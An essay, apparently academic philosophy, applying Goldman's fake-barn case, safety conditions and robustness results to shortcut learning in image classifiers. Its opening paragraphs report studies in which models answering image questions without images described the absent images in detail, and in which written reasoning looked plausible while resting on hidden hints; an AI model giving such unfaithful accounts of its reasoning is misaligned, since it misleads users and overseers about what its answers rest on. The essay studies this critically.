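The cue need not be in the image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without showing them the images. The OpenAI and Google models ran in their reasoning modes. On six standard benchmarks, the four models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Some of that is chance, because most of the questions are multiple-choice. But chance cannot explain why GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. The models also described the missing images in detail, so their written reasoning did not show that they had no images.

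Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only patterns in the wording and structure of the questions. They conclude only that a high score cannot show that a model uses the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) supports this with eleven models, all of which did worse on questions that the researchers had written directly from the image to reduce clues in the wording.

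Models that write out their reasoning can also take shortcuts in text. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right when the prompt contains a hint and wrong once researchers remove the hint. The written steps can still look plausible. The rat experiment used the same method, with the smell of paint as the hint.

A correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut, however. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes training agents (models that can use tools such as web search) on a mixture of factual and maths questions. The researchers added a tag whose wording suggested web search to factual questions, for which searching is useful. When they later put the same tag on maths problems, needless searches rose by 39.2 points on one set and 19.9 on another. In the reverse experiment, a tag that suggested programming, placed on maths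 questions in training, produced almost no needless use of the programming tool on factual questions, although the imbalance in the data was the same. The agents had steadily improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so they may have had too little success with the programming tool to learn to associate it with the tag.

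## The fake-barn reading, step by step

The fake-barn reading compares a classifier that has left its home environment with Henry after he has driven in among the façades. For the grass classifier, the argument goes like this:

1. At home, grass separates the photographs that show cows from nearly all the others, so the classifier's positive verdicts are mostly true.
2. Elsewhere, for example in hill country where most fields are empty, look-alikes are common. A look-alike here is any photograph that shows grass but no cow.
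3. Occasionally the classifier gets a photograph from the hills that does show a cow on grass. Its verdict, "cow", is then true, and it reached that verdict in its usual way.
4. The verdict could easily have been false, because the classifier would have given it for any of the look-alikes as well.
5. A true verdict reached in the usual way is not knowledge if, in those surroundings, it could easily have been false.

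The classifier therefore does not know that the photograph shows a cow, for the same reason that Henry does not know that he sees a barn.

| In the barn story | In the classifier's case |
|---|---|
| Ordinary country | The home environment |
| The district of façades | Hill country with mostly empty fields |
| A façade | A photograph of grass without a cow |
| The look of a barn from the road | Grass |
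| The real barn that Henry sees | A photograph of a cow on grass |
| Henry's belief that it is a barn | The verdict "cow" |

Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument in print. Its parts come from work on human knowledge, and Vandenburgh comes closest to combining them for machines. Other writers who discuss luck in AI tend to use Gettier's cases instead. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes a language model that recommended a change to a program and explained that it would reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data from memory. The change did improve performance, but not for that reason. Chacón Sartori treats this as a Gettier-style lucky success and does not discuss fake barns.

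The claim about the home environment is easy to support. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a standard classifier can meet its training objective with just a few spurious features. A generative classifier, which learns what the whole input looks like for each class, must also learn the relevant features. Look-alikes occur in practice too. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, Janelle Shane describes how Microsoft's image-recognition service reported sheep in pictures of treeless, grassy landscapes with no sheep in them. In one case, real sheep were nearby but outside the picture.

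Ordinary country and the classifier's home environment match less well. Papier-mâché barns are rare almost everywhere, so Henry's eyesight is a good guide to barns wherever he normally goes. Most grass has no cow on it, but the classifier's home is a collection of photographs in which fields appear mainly because there are cows in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* separates global reliability, over all or many of a method's applications, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one in question. Henry's method is reliable globally but fails locally, while the grass classifier's may be reliable only locally, at home. On theories that require both kinds of reliability, as Goldman's did by 1986, the classifier's correct answers might not count as knowledge even at home if people used it everywhere.

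### The dachshund, the wolf and the twins

The argument requires the classifier to reach the same verdict on the look-alikes, and to reach it in the same way. Goldman explains why with an example. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that he is looking at a dog. Wolves often come to this field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for malamutes or German shepherds, so if he had been looking at a wolf, he would still have believed that it was a dog. But surely he knows that the dachshund is a dog.

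The possible mistake about the wolf does no harm because it would come about through a different appearance. Oscar recognises a dachshund by its long body, small size and droopy ears, and a wolf has none of these. Goldman concludes that a possible mistake counts against a belief only if the situation that would produce it is a perceptual equivalent of the actual one. Suppose that someone sees an object and that the resulting visual experience makes them believe that it has some property, such as being a dog. Another situation is a perceptual equivalent, for that person at that time and for that property, if and only if:

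- it would cause the person to have a visual experience;
- that experience would make the person believe that the object in the situation has the property;
- that experience would not differ from the actual one in any respect that is causally relevant to the belief.

A situation consists of an object, all its own properties, and its relation to the viewer, including distance, orientation and conditions such as the light. A person doesn't know that an object has a property if there is a relevant perceptual equivalent of the situation in which the object lacks that property. For Henry, the equivalent is a façade seen from about the same place on the road.

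Two situations can be perceptual equivalents even if the experiences differ, as long as the differences don't affect the belief. In Goldman's example, Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly believes that she is Judy. She has an identical twin, Trudy, whose eyebrows have a different shape. Sam's eyes register the shape, but he has never learned to connect it with Judy. If he had met Trudy, his experience would have been slightly different, but he would still have believed that she was Judy. So meeting Trudy is a perceptual equivalent of meeting Judy for Sam, and if Trudy might well have been there, he doesn't know that he is looking at Judy.

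To apply the definition to the brown cow on the Alpine pasture, we can treat the whole photograph as the object, since that is what the network classifies, and showing a cow as the property. The internal state the network computes from the pixels takes the place of the visual experience. If we replace the cow with a sheep and leave the pasture as it was, many details of that state may change, but the part that represents grass stays the same, and only that part determines the verdict. The sheep's body, like Trudy's eyebrows, makes no difference to the verdict. The photograph of the sheep is therefore a perceptual equivalent of the photograph of the cow, and so is a photograph of the empty pasture.

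Whether the sheep defeats the classifier's knowledge then depends on whether it is a relevant alternative. Perceptual equivalence is not enough, as Goldman shows by imagining devices that bend the light from a wolf so that it looks to Oscar exactly like Dack. That situation is also a perceptual equivalent, but it is so unusual that nobody would deny Oscar knowledge because of it. Sheep are just as far-fetched in a photograph collection that contains only cows and car parks, but not on a road through sheep farms. The classifier could therefore process the same photograph of a cow identically in both places, and on this account its verdict could be knowledge in the collection but not on the road.

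Goldman describes how people tend to judge which alternatives are relevant, but he gives no rule for deciding. People are more likely to treat an alternative as relevant if it is likely in the circumstances or resembles the actual situation. Their own context also matters, so someone who has just been discussing Descartes's evil demon may take the demon seriously for a while. An engineer who has just read about shortcut learning may similarly think of empty pastures even when the classifier is used on images like those it was trained on. Goldman is inclined to think that the meaning of "know" does not settle who is right in such cases.

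### Verdicts with more than one source

The dachshund example also limits what we can conclude from a real network's mistakes. Imagine a network that recognises cows by the muzzle in close-ups and by the grass in distant views, and that calls empty pastures "cow". That mistake counts against its verdict on a distant cow, which also relied on grass, but not against its verdict on a close-up of a cow in a shed, which relied on the muzzle. The empty pasture is as irrelevant to the close-up as the wolf is to the dachshund. An error rate averaged over many photographs doesn't reveal which features drove a particular verdict. To find out, one has to edit that photograph, as DeGrave and colleagues edited their X-rays.

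Most networks add up evidence from many features, so a spurious feature can be harmless. Vandenburgh gives an example in which a model has to classify *x* as 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5. When *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3, and when *x* is 0, *z* is 0. So *y* affects the calculation, but the model is always right. In Goldman's terms, no situation in which *x* is 0 is a perceptual equivalent of one in which it is 1.

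Goldman's definition of a perceptual equivalent is less clear when the spurious feature is the stronger one. Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.6 points for grass and 0.3 for a muzzle, and answers "cow" when the total is above 0.5. It answers "cow" for a cow on grass (0.9) and for an empty pasture (0.6), but "no cow" for a cow on a beach (0.3). The muzzle raised the score for the cow on grass, but the verdict would have been the same without it, so it is unclear whether the muzzle was causally relevant to that verdict. If raising the score is enough, the empty pasture differs from the cow on grass in a causally relevant respect, so it is not a perceptual equivalent and cannot count against the verdict. Goldman had in mind visual patterns that an experience either fits or does not fit, so his definition does not settle the question. It seems better to count a feature as relevant only if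 the verdict depended on it, because otherwise a network could gain knowledge from a feature that made no difference to its answer.

### Façades fool everyone

An obvious objection is that Goldman's façades fool every traveller, while any child can tell a sheep from a cow. The classifier's trouble therefore seems to come from the classifier itself, whereas Henry's comes entirely from the district.

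In *Trustworthy AI*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) give reason to take this difference seriously. They retell the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of a man called Roger, who sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but now and then labels a cube as something like a hippopotamus. One such mistake would make us doubt that his beliefs about cubes were ever well justified, however good his record. Rathkopf and Heinrichs use the term "strange errors" for mistakes that people would find radically wrong and that arise from changes to the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant. They conclude that we need to know what a model's errors are like as well as how many it makes.

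Some of the classifier's mistakes fit this definition better than others. When the classifier misses a cow because it is standing on sand, it is responding to a change that people consider irrelevant. When it calls an empty pasture "cow", the change is that there is no cow, which is what people would look for. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt whether a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers. Still, they are right that people do not make mistakes like these.

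Goldman's story of the twins supplies a reply. Perceptual equivalence is relative to the perceiver. Judy and Trudy are perceptually equivalent for Sam but not for their mother, who can tell them apart. Even so, Sam doesn't know that he is looking at Judy if Trudy might well have been there instead. By the same reasoning, a sheep can count against the classifier's verdict even if it wouldn't fool people, as long as it would lead the classifier to the same answer in the same way.

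Experiments on networks suggest that their perceptual equivalents can be very different from ours. Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), a model metamer is an input that differs from a reference image but produces the same activations, or internal responses, at a chosen layer of a network. If the match is exact and the later layers depend only on that layer, the network processes both inputs identically from there on and gives the same answer, so they are perceptual equivalents for it. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could make some sense of metamers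 that matched an early layer, but those that matched a deep layer looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Changes to the networks' training made the metamers easier to recognise, but none fully closed the gap between people and the networks.

Vandenburgh answers a version of the objection by arguing that mistaking a façade for a barn also seems strange if one thinks about what the two are made of. A creature that could see at a glance what things are made of would find Henry's mistake as absurd as we find the classifier's. Errors of this kind are therefore not unique to machines, and what matters is how likely they are in the environment where the machine is used.

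This reply shows that look-alikes can defeat knowledge without fooling everyone, but not that the luck lies only in the surroundings. In each case, a change in either the surroundings or the perceiver could remove the problem. Sam would know he was seeing Judy if Trudy moved abroad, or if he learned to tell them apart by their eyebrows. Henry would know he was seeing a barn if someone cleared away the façades, or if he learned to spot papier-mâché. Goldman makes equivalence relative to time because training and experience can sharpen perception. Similarly, a classifier retrained on sheep may stop treating them as cows. We blame the district in Henry's case and the classifier in the other because we expect different things of Henry and the classifier. That may be fair, since the classifier's job is to recognise cows, but those expectations aren't part of Goldman's test.

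### Knowing at home

If passing Goldman's test is enough for knowledge, the grass classifier knows that there are cows in photographs from its home environment. Its verdict is true, the grass produced it in the usual way, and sheep and empty pastures are too rare there to be relevant. Many people will find this conclusion absurd, because the classifier could not tell a cow from a sheep or an empty pasture.

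A defender of the fake-barn reading cannot simply drop this consequence, because Henry's case depends on the contrast between ordinary country, where he knows, and the façades, where he doesn't. If the grass classifier did not know at home either, whatever was missing there would also be missing in the hills, and would explain why it doesn't know there without any look-alikes. The classifier would then be no more like Henry than someone who guesses.

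In ordinary country Henry can't tell a barn from a façade, yet nearly everyone says that he knows a barn when he sees one. This is the best reason for accepting the consequence, since it isn't clear why we should demand more of the classifier. Goldman was willing to apply the word "know" to simple devices, at least figuratively. He thinks we are tempted to say that a door with an electric eye "knows" you are coming because it reliably tells something from nothing, though it would be odd to say that the door has good reasons or adequate evidence. But the door responds to the person who is coming, and a critic will object that the grass classifier never responds to the cow.

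Goldman thinks that knowledge may require more than the ability to tell things apart. Suppose Sam has never been able to tell the twins apart. One day he hits his head, and from then on he takes someone for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. Neither twin has had such a mole before, but Judy happens to develop one that same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that he knows he is seeing Judy when he sees her. Goldman therefore adds that the tendency to form the belief must have "an appropriate genesis". He admits that he cannot say exactly what that is, but suggests that it may involve experience with the objects.

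By that standard, the grass classifier does fairly well. It learned to answer "cow" when there is grass from many photographs of real cows, and cows do live on grass. The Covid classifiers that relied on left-right markers are closer to Sam after his fall. They also learned from examples, but the markers matched the disease only because of how developers happened to assemble the images. Goldman's extra condition is too vague to settle either case, but it suggests that some shortcuts are better candidates than others for knowledge at home.

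### Vandenburgh's two comparisons

Vandenburgh gives different accounts of distribution shift and shortcuts, and compares only shift with the fake barns. The main example is a Covid detector that separates Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, Vandenburgh counts the detector's diagnoses as reliable and safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. In the same way, Henry is right about the barn for the right reason but lacks knowledge because of the high chance of error around him.

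The detector in this example need not rely on a shortcut, because it could be examining the lungs, where the two diseases might look alike. Vandenburgh does mention models that rely on background cues, such as an animal's typical habitat, and may fail in a zoo or backyard. But as with the barns, that problem is local and need not make the process unreliable overall.

Vandenburgh thinks relying on a shortcut is a different fault, even if the model is highly accurate. Someone who reads a stopped clock is using a good method and has bad luck with the clock, whereas someone who trusts a Covid detector that goes by the space above a patient's shoulders is using a method that itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh finds this closer to the Blue Bus case, in which a company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a court has to decide whether it caused a crash. The company probably did, but its share of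 the buses isn't enough for anyone to know that.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan make a similar division in their survey of the field, *Reliability in Machine Learning*. They treat natural distribution shift as a change in background conditions, and shortcut learning as a peculiarity of how models learn. The fake-barn reading of shortcuts needs both, because the shortcut makes the classifier treat an empty pasture like a cow and the shift explains why there are so many empty pastures.

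Vandenburgh's discussion of a model that recognises gulls by the water behind them makes it harder to accept that such a classifier knows anything, even in its usual environment. If we replace the gull with a warbler and leave the water, the model still labels the image "gull". Vandenburgh concludes that its correct answer about the gull was unsafe, even though the model could be very reliable in the real world. This is hard to reconcile with the Covid detector case, where diagnoses were safe as long as SARS was rare. If warblers are rarely seen against water, that mistake seems just as remote. Vandenburgh would probably answer that the animal and the background are separate things that we can change independently, but Vandenburgh also acknowledges that they are not independent in nature.

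Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, replaces closeness between possible worlds with a causal test. A belief passes if it is causally connected to its evidence and nothing that would break this connection has happened or is likely to happen. Henry's belief fails because something other than a barn is likely to produce the look of a barn in his district. Vandenburgh prefers to measure that likelihood by how often this happens locally rather than in the world at large.

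This test rules out many beliefs that rest on good statistics. Suppose either Jake or Barbara stole your phone, and men commit nine in ten phone thefts. Vandenburgh holds that you cannot know on this basis that Jake took it, even if he did. This example is closer to the grass classifier than the Blue Bus case is, because being a man is a fact about Jake himself, just as the grass is a fact about the particular photograph. But grass is causally connected to cows, because farmers put cows where there is grass to eat. Vandenburgh accepts connections that run from the evidence to the fact, such as a plane ticket that will cause someone to be in Paris. So the grass classifier could pass the test at home and fail it in the hills, as the fake-barn reading requires. A Covid classifier that relies on the style of a marker would fail everywhere, since the marker neither causes the disease nor results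 from it.

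## When a distribution shift brings error close

Vandenburgh's causal test depends on which errors are likely, much as Goldman's depends on which alternatives are relevant. Both therefore need an account of how common look-alikes must be before a correct verdict counts as lucky. One sheep in ten thousand photographs hardly seems enough, but a road through sheep farms probably has enough.

### A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

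Vandenburgh proposes a way to measure how close error is for the detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. We treat the patient as a random draw from the people who come to this particular hospital, and ask how probable it is that the patient has SARS, given that the detector's output is "Covid". If that probability is above some threshold, a SARS patient is a near possibility, and even the detector's correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe.

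Suppose the detector answers "Covid" for every patient with Covid or SARS and for nobody else. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, it gives that answer 101 times and is wrong once, so a patient labeled "Covid" has about a 1% chance of having SARS. With 50 SARS patients and the same 100 Covid patients, the chance is 50 in 150, or a third.

The healthy patients don't affect the share of Covid labels that are wrong, because the detector never labels them as having Covid, but they do raise its accuracy. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, ten with Covid and ten with SARS, the detector is 99% accurate even though half of its Covid labels are wrong.

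For the grass classifier, a 10% threshold would mean that look-alikes matter once there is more than one for every nine photographs of cows on grass. With a 1% threshold, more than one for every 99 would be enough. Vandenburgh doesn't give a figure, and *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* leaves open whether the threshold is the same in every case or depends on context.

There may be no exact figure to find. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of safety, thinks closeness is vague because knowledge is. He also thinks we decide which cases are similar partly by asking whether we would say the person knows. The barn story doesn't provide a figure either, since Goldman says only that the district is full of façades, and Gendler and Hawthorne's *The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (2005) suggests that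 the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have supported a stable verdict that the driver doesn't know.

The result also depends on what counts as a single possibility. Vandenburgh discusses a party that fifty people have said they will attend, each with a 10% chance of not turning up. If each absence is improbable enough to ignore, the belief that all fifty will come can pass the causal test, although the chance that they all do is about half a percent. The same problem could arise with look-alikes. Suppose sheep, goats, horses and seven other kinds of animal each account for 5% of a classifier's "cow" verdicts. If the threshold for ignoring a possibility is 10%, each kind falls below it, but half the verdicts are wrong. It seems better to count everything that shows the cue without the target as one possibility. Vandenburgh does this for the barns, using a single variable for anything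 other than a barn that produces the appearance of one.

Another problem is that the probability of error given the verdict covers every way of reaching that verdict. If the network that relies on muzzles in close-ups and grass in distant views often mistakes empty pastures for cows, this probability is high even for a close-up. Those mistakes shouldn't count there, as with Goldman's dachshund. Vandenburgh's causal test avoids this problem by using the probability of error given the evidence. For the grass classifier the two probabilities are the same, since it answers "cow" exactly when there is grass.

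### Home, the shared pasture and the beach

A second invented example with the grass classifier shows which changes of surroundings make a right verdict lucky. Each photograph shows one animal, and half the animals are cows. At home, 95% of the cows and 5% of the other animals are on grass. On a shared pasture, where cows graze with sheep and horses, the figures are 95% and 90%. On a beach, they are 10% and 1%.

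For 100 cows and 100 other animals in each place, the results are as follows.

| Place | Cows on grass | Others on grass | Right answers | Right "cow" verdicts | Right "no cow" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 95 | 5 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Shared pasture | 95 | 90 | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 95 of 185 (51%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Beach | 10 | 1 | 109 of 200 (54.5%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 99 of 189 (52%) |

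The classifier's accuracy is almost equally bad on the shared pasture and on the beach, at little above 50%. But its "cow" labels are far more reliable on the beach. It rarely labels an animal "cow" there, and when it does, it is right ten times out of eleven, because hardly any of the other animals there are standing on grass. On the pasture, it labels nearly every animal "cow" and is wrong about half the time.

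Only the pasture resembles Henry's district. A correct "cow" there is like Henry's correct "barn", since the next animal the classifier calls a cow has about an even chance of being something else. With any threshold between 10% and 48%, the "cow" verdicts on the pasture are unsafe and those at home and on the beach are safe. With a threshold of 7%, the beach verdicts would be unsafe too, but their error rate is much closer to the rate at home than to the rate on the pasture.

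On the beach, the classifier misses 90 of the 100 cows. This is a serious fault in a cow detector, but it doesn't make the classifier's "cow" verdicts lucky. Similarly, if Henry drove through a district where farmers had disguised most of their barns as haystacks, he would overlook many barns but would still know an undisguised one when he saw it.

On the beach, barely half of the classifier's "no cow" verdicts are right, and those are right by luck. If it correctly answers "no cow" for a dog on the sand, it could easily have given the same answer for a cow there. So a place can be a fake-barn district for one verdict but not for the other.

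A measured fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a classifier's right answers have become lucky. Beery and colleagues found many more errors at new camera locations, but the overall figure could not show whether the extra errors were like those on the pasture or like those on the beach. Some shifts leave a classifier unable to give a verdict, rather than making it give a wrong one. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, mention a system for diagnosing an eye disease that could not grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand because staff had taken them in poor light. Such a system fails its patients, but that doesn't make its correct grades lucky.

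A shift can also bring error close without changing accuracy. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, distinguish shifts that change a spurious correlation from label shifts, which change the share of each label. The move from home to the pasture is the first kind, because half the animals are still cows but grass no longer indicates which ones.

Suppose a label shift leaves only 100 cows among 2,000 animals, while grass appears with cows and with other animals at the same rates as in the original distribution. The classifier answers "cow" for 95 of the cows and 95 of the 1,900 other animals. Half of its "cow" answers are now wrong, though its accuracy is still 95%. The same would be true of a classifier that used the animal's shape and made mistakes at the same rates, so this problem isn't unique to classifiers that use shortcuts.

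Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness is useful here because it forces us to say what is supposed to stay the same. It has four parts:

- the target, which is the thing that should remain stable;
- the modifier, which is the thing that changes;
- the domain, which is the range of changes under consideration;
- the tolerance, which is how far the target may move.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. They add that the right tolerance depends on the use, and should be much lower for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

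In the example, the modifier is the mix of photographs and the domain is the three places. If the tolerance is ten percentage points and the target is accuracy, the classifier is not robust to a move to the pasture or the beach. If the target is instead the share of "cow" verdicts that are right, the classifier is robust to a move to the beach, where that share falls by four points, but not to the pasture. The second target is the relevant one for fake-barn luck.

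### Close images and close situations

Safety concerns what could easily have happened. Vandenburgh gives two examples to show that closeness in this sense is different from the distance between two images, measured, say, by the average difference between their pixel values.

Suppose a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left of where they stood for the actual X-ray. This could easily have happened, but the two images may be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, because pixels that showed bone now show lung and vice versa. An extreme case is a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the distance is as large as it can be.

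In the other example, the detector correctly diagnoses Covid from an X-ray. In an imagined variant, the patient doesn't have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records to make the X-ray look exactly like the actual one. The distance between the images is zero, but the situations are far apart, because a great deal would have to be different for the hack to happen.

The same goes for the brown cow on the Alpine pasture. Replacing the cow with a sheep of another colour and size changes many pixels, but in sheep country a sheep could easily have been there instead. We can't tell from the photograph alone how close that possibility is.

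Deliberate manipulation can also bring error close. Vandenburgh cites a method that changes a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but argues that a model can be safe without withstanding every such attack, although many engineers think it should. A mule painted to look like a zebra can fool people, yet visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at a zebra. On this view, safety depends on whether attackers are likely to be present where people use the model, and an organisation can make that less likely by controlling who has access to the inputs. It can't do so on social media, where the owners of automated accounts have good reason to disguise them, so there it may be justified to demand that a model withstand any attack. Vandenburgh adds that if generated pictures become common enough on a platform, nobody will be able to know that a genuine picture there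 is genuine without further evidence.

### Rare errors that could easily have happened

The threshold measures closeness by probability, but Pritchard distinguishes the two, as in the lottery ticket and Olympic race examples. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, describes a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose "winner" dies gruesomely. Any one person is very unlikely to be picked, but Pritchard holds that everyone runs a high risk because being picked is a close possibility. On this view, selling more tickets wouldn't lower the risk. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that adding tickets to a fair lottery makes each win less probable but no less close. Conversely, Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, notes that an event with a fair probability may still be remote.

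This causes trouble for the fake-barn reading. Suppose a computer draws photographs at random from the home collection. Five of every hundred photographs that show grass have some other animal in them, and the computer could have drawn one of those as easily as any other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close case, so a single such photograph would make every "cow" verdict unsafe. Even Pritchard's looser condition allows no error in the closest worlds, and a world where the computer draws a different photograph seems very close. The classifier would then know nothing at home either, and home would not contrast with the shared pasture.

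Vandenburgh gives a reason to prefer probability, using an example adapted from Juan Comesaña. Andy is giving a party at his house and doesn't want John to come. He has asked Judy to invite people, and to tell him if she invites John, so that he can move the party. John happens to introduce himself to Judy as Jack, and she tells him that the party is at Andy's house, which is true. If he had given his usual name, Andy would have moved the party and John would have had a false belief. John came very close to error, but he does seem to know where the party is. Vandenburgh's explanation is that people rarely move a party after telling guests where it is, and one near miss doesn't change how often they do so.

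But a threshold on its own implies that people can know from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost, since the chance of error is far below any reasonable cutoff. Vandenburgh excludes this belief because the odds have no causal connection with the result of the draw. The threshold therefore needs the causal requirement as well. With that addition, it seems the better measure for a classifier that processes thousands of photographs, because it distinguishes a collection with a few look-alikes from one that is full of them.

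Pritchard recommends safeguards such as a backup safety system in a nuclear power station, because they make a disaster remote as well as improbable. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a separate check that responds to the animal and not to the grass.

### One margin for every verdict

Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, under fairly natural assumptions, every useful classifier has some verdicts that a small change could alter, so engineers can't avoid these questions by making every verdict robust.

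The proof starts with a way of measuring the distance between inputs and a fixed margin, which can be as small as we like. A model gives an answer robustly on an input if it gives the same answer on every input within the margin. An answer is robust everywhere if the model gives it robustly whenever it gives it at all. Hornischer also assumes that the inputs are connected, meaning that we can change any realistic image gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. The theorem is that an answer can be robust everywhere only if the model gives it on every input or on none. The argument is short:

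1. Suppose that "cow" is robust everywhere, and that the model answers "cow" on image A but not on image B.
2. Since the inputs are connected, there is a series of realistic images that starts with A and ends with B, in which each image is within the margin of the next.
3. The model answers "cow" on A, and does so robustly, so it also answers "cow" on the next image in the series.
4. That answer is robust too, so the model answers "cow" on the image after that, and so on to the end.
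5. The model therefore answers "cow" on B, which contradicts the first step.

Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary where the answer changes, and inputs just inside that boundary have no margin. Hornischer notes that this resembles Williamson's argument about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If feeling cold always put the person in a position to know that they felt cold, the same step-by-step reasoning would show that they still felt cold at noon.

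Hornischer compares robustness to safety, but the theorem doesn't quite show that every useful classifier must have some unsafe verdicts. Robustness requires the answer to stay the same on nearby inputs, whereas safety requires only that the answer be true on the nearby inputs where the classifier still gives it. A perfect classifier would change its answer exactly at the boundary between cows and everything else, so its verdicts could all be safe even though those near the boundary are not robust.

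By contrast, a version of the same argument shows that some of the grass classifier's right verdicts are unsafe by this standard, however small the margin. If we gradually change a photograph of a cow on a pasture into one of the empty pasture, leaving the grass as it is, the classifier answers "cow" throughout. It is right at the start and wrong at the end, so somewhere in the series a right verdict lies within the margin of a wrong one. Measuring the closeness of situations instead of images might not help, since Hornischer's theorem holds for any fixed similarity relation, as long as a chain of similar cases connects every case to every other.

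Such a classifier can still give safe verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks slowly backwards until it is a blur. At the start they know that it is a pencil, and by the end they are guessing, with no clear point at which the change happens. The later guess doesn't mean that they didn't know at the start. Safety is a condition on individual beliefs, and requiring every verdict to be safe would be a stricter standard than we apply to people.

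Hornischer considers two weaker kinds of robustness. One lets the margin vary from input to input, so that an input near the boundary needs only a tiny one. Nearly every network meets this standard, because the scores of typical networks vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a network answers "stop sign" whenever its score is above 0.9. If an image scores 0.91, a small enough change will leave the score above 0.9, so the answer counts as robust even if a small sticker would change it.

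The other kind is probabilistic and requires that the model would give the same answer on most similar inputs, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Hornischer finds this promising but in need of further work. It resembles Vandenburgh's threshold, but it measures whether the answer would stay the same, and the grass classifier gives the same answer when the cow is removed from the image, even though that answer is then wrong.

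## The rival reading: intervening luck

The grass classifier still outputs "cow" when someone removes the cow from the photograph. On the fake-barn reading, the photograph of the empty pasture is another look-alike, which matters only where such photographs are common. But the same result also supports a rival reading, on which the classifier is more like the farmer with the hidden sheep than like Henry.

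The argument goes like this:

1. Henry's belief responds to the barn. If the ground had been bare, he would not have believed that he was looking at a barn.
2. The classifier's verdict responds to the grass. If the cow had not been there, the verdict would still have been "cow".
3. So the cow makes the verdict true without having helped to produce it.
4. If whatever makes an answer true has no connection with the ground of the answer, the answer is true by coincidence. This is intervening luck, as with the hidden sheep and the stopped clock.

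If the argument works, it applies at home as well as in the hills. The 96% of positive verdicts that are true at home would then be coincidences, and counting look-alikes would be pointless.

Engineers define shortcuts in a way that fits step 2. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on instructions and camera images, defines a shortcut policy as one that depends strongly on an irrelevant visual cue and hardly varies with the instruction. In training, each task comes with its own cue, so a robot that follows the cue does what the instruction requires. To expose the shortcut, researchers pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another, so that the robot cannot follow both. With the usual pairing the robot succeeds, but the instruction contributes almost nothing to its success.

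However, step 4 does not follow directly from step 3. The cow did not help produce the verdict, but it may still be connected to the grass that did.

### Henry and the silos

Suppose Henry calls out "barn" whenever he sees a silo and pays no attention to barns. He first drives through a district where every silo stands beside a barn, because farmers there build silos to store feed for the animals in their barns. He is right every time. His belief responds to the silo, and he would have held it even if someone had pulled down the barn and left the silo, so the first three steps apply to him as well as to the classifier. Yet it seems wrong to call him lucky. The silo is there because of the barn, just as the lava in Goldman's example is there because of the eruption.

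He then enters a district where a grain merchant has put up dozens of silos with no barns near them. Henry sees a silo, calls out "barn", and is right because a barn stands beside it. The kind of luck depends on who built the silo, which Henry can't tell from the road. If the farmer built it to feed the animals in that barn, the luck is environmental, because the usual link between silo and barn held and the only problem is that most of the other silos would have misled him. If the merchant built it and somebody else's barn happens to stand next to it, the luck is intervening, because the link failed and a coincidence made Henry right.

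The classifier's right answers divide in the same way. A cow grazing in hill country is on grass for the usual reason, even if nearly all the fields around it are empty, while a cow that a film crew has led onto a football pitch is on grass for an unusual one. The classifier correctly answers "cow" for both, but only its answer for the cow on the pitch is right by coincidence. So the rival reading seems correct for some odd photographs and wrong for most.

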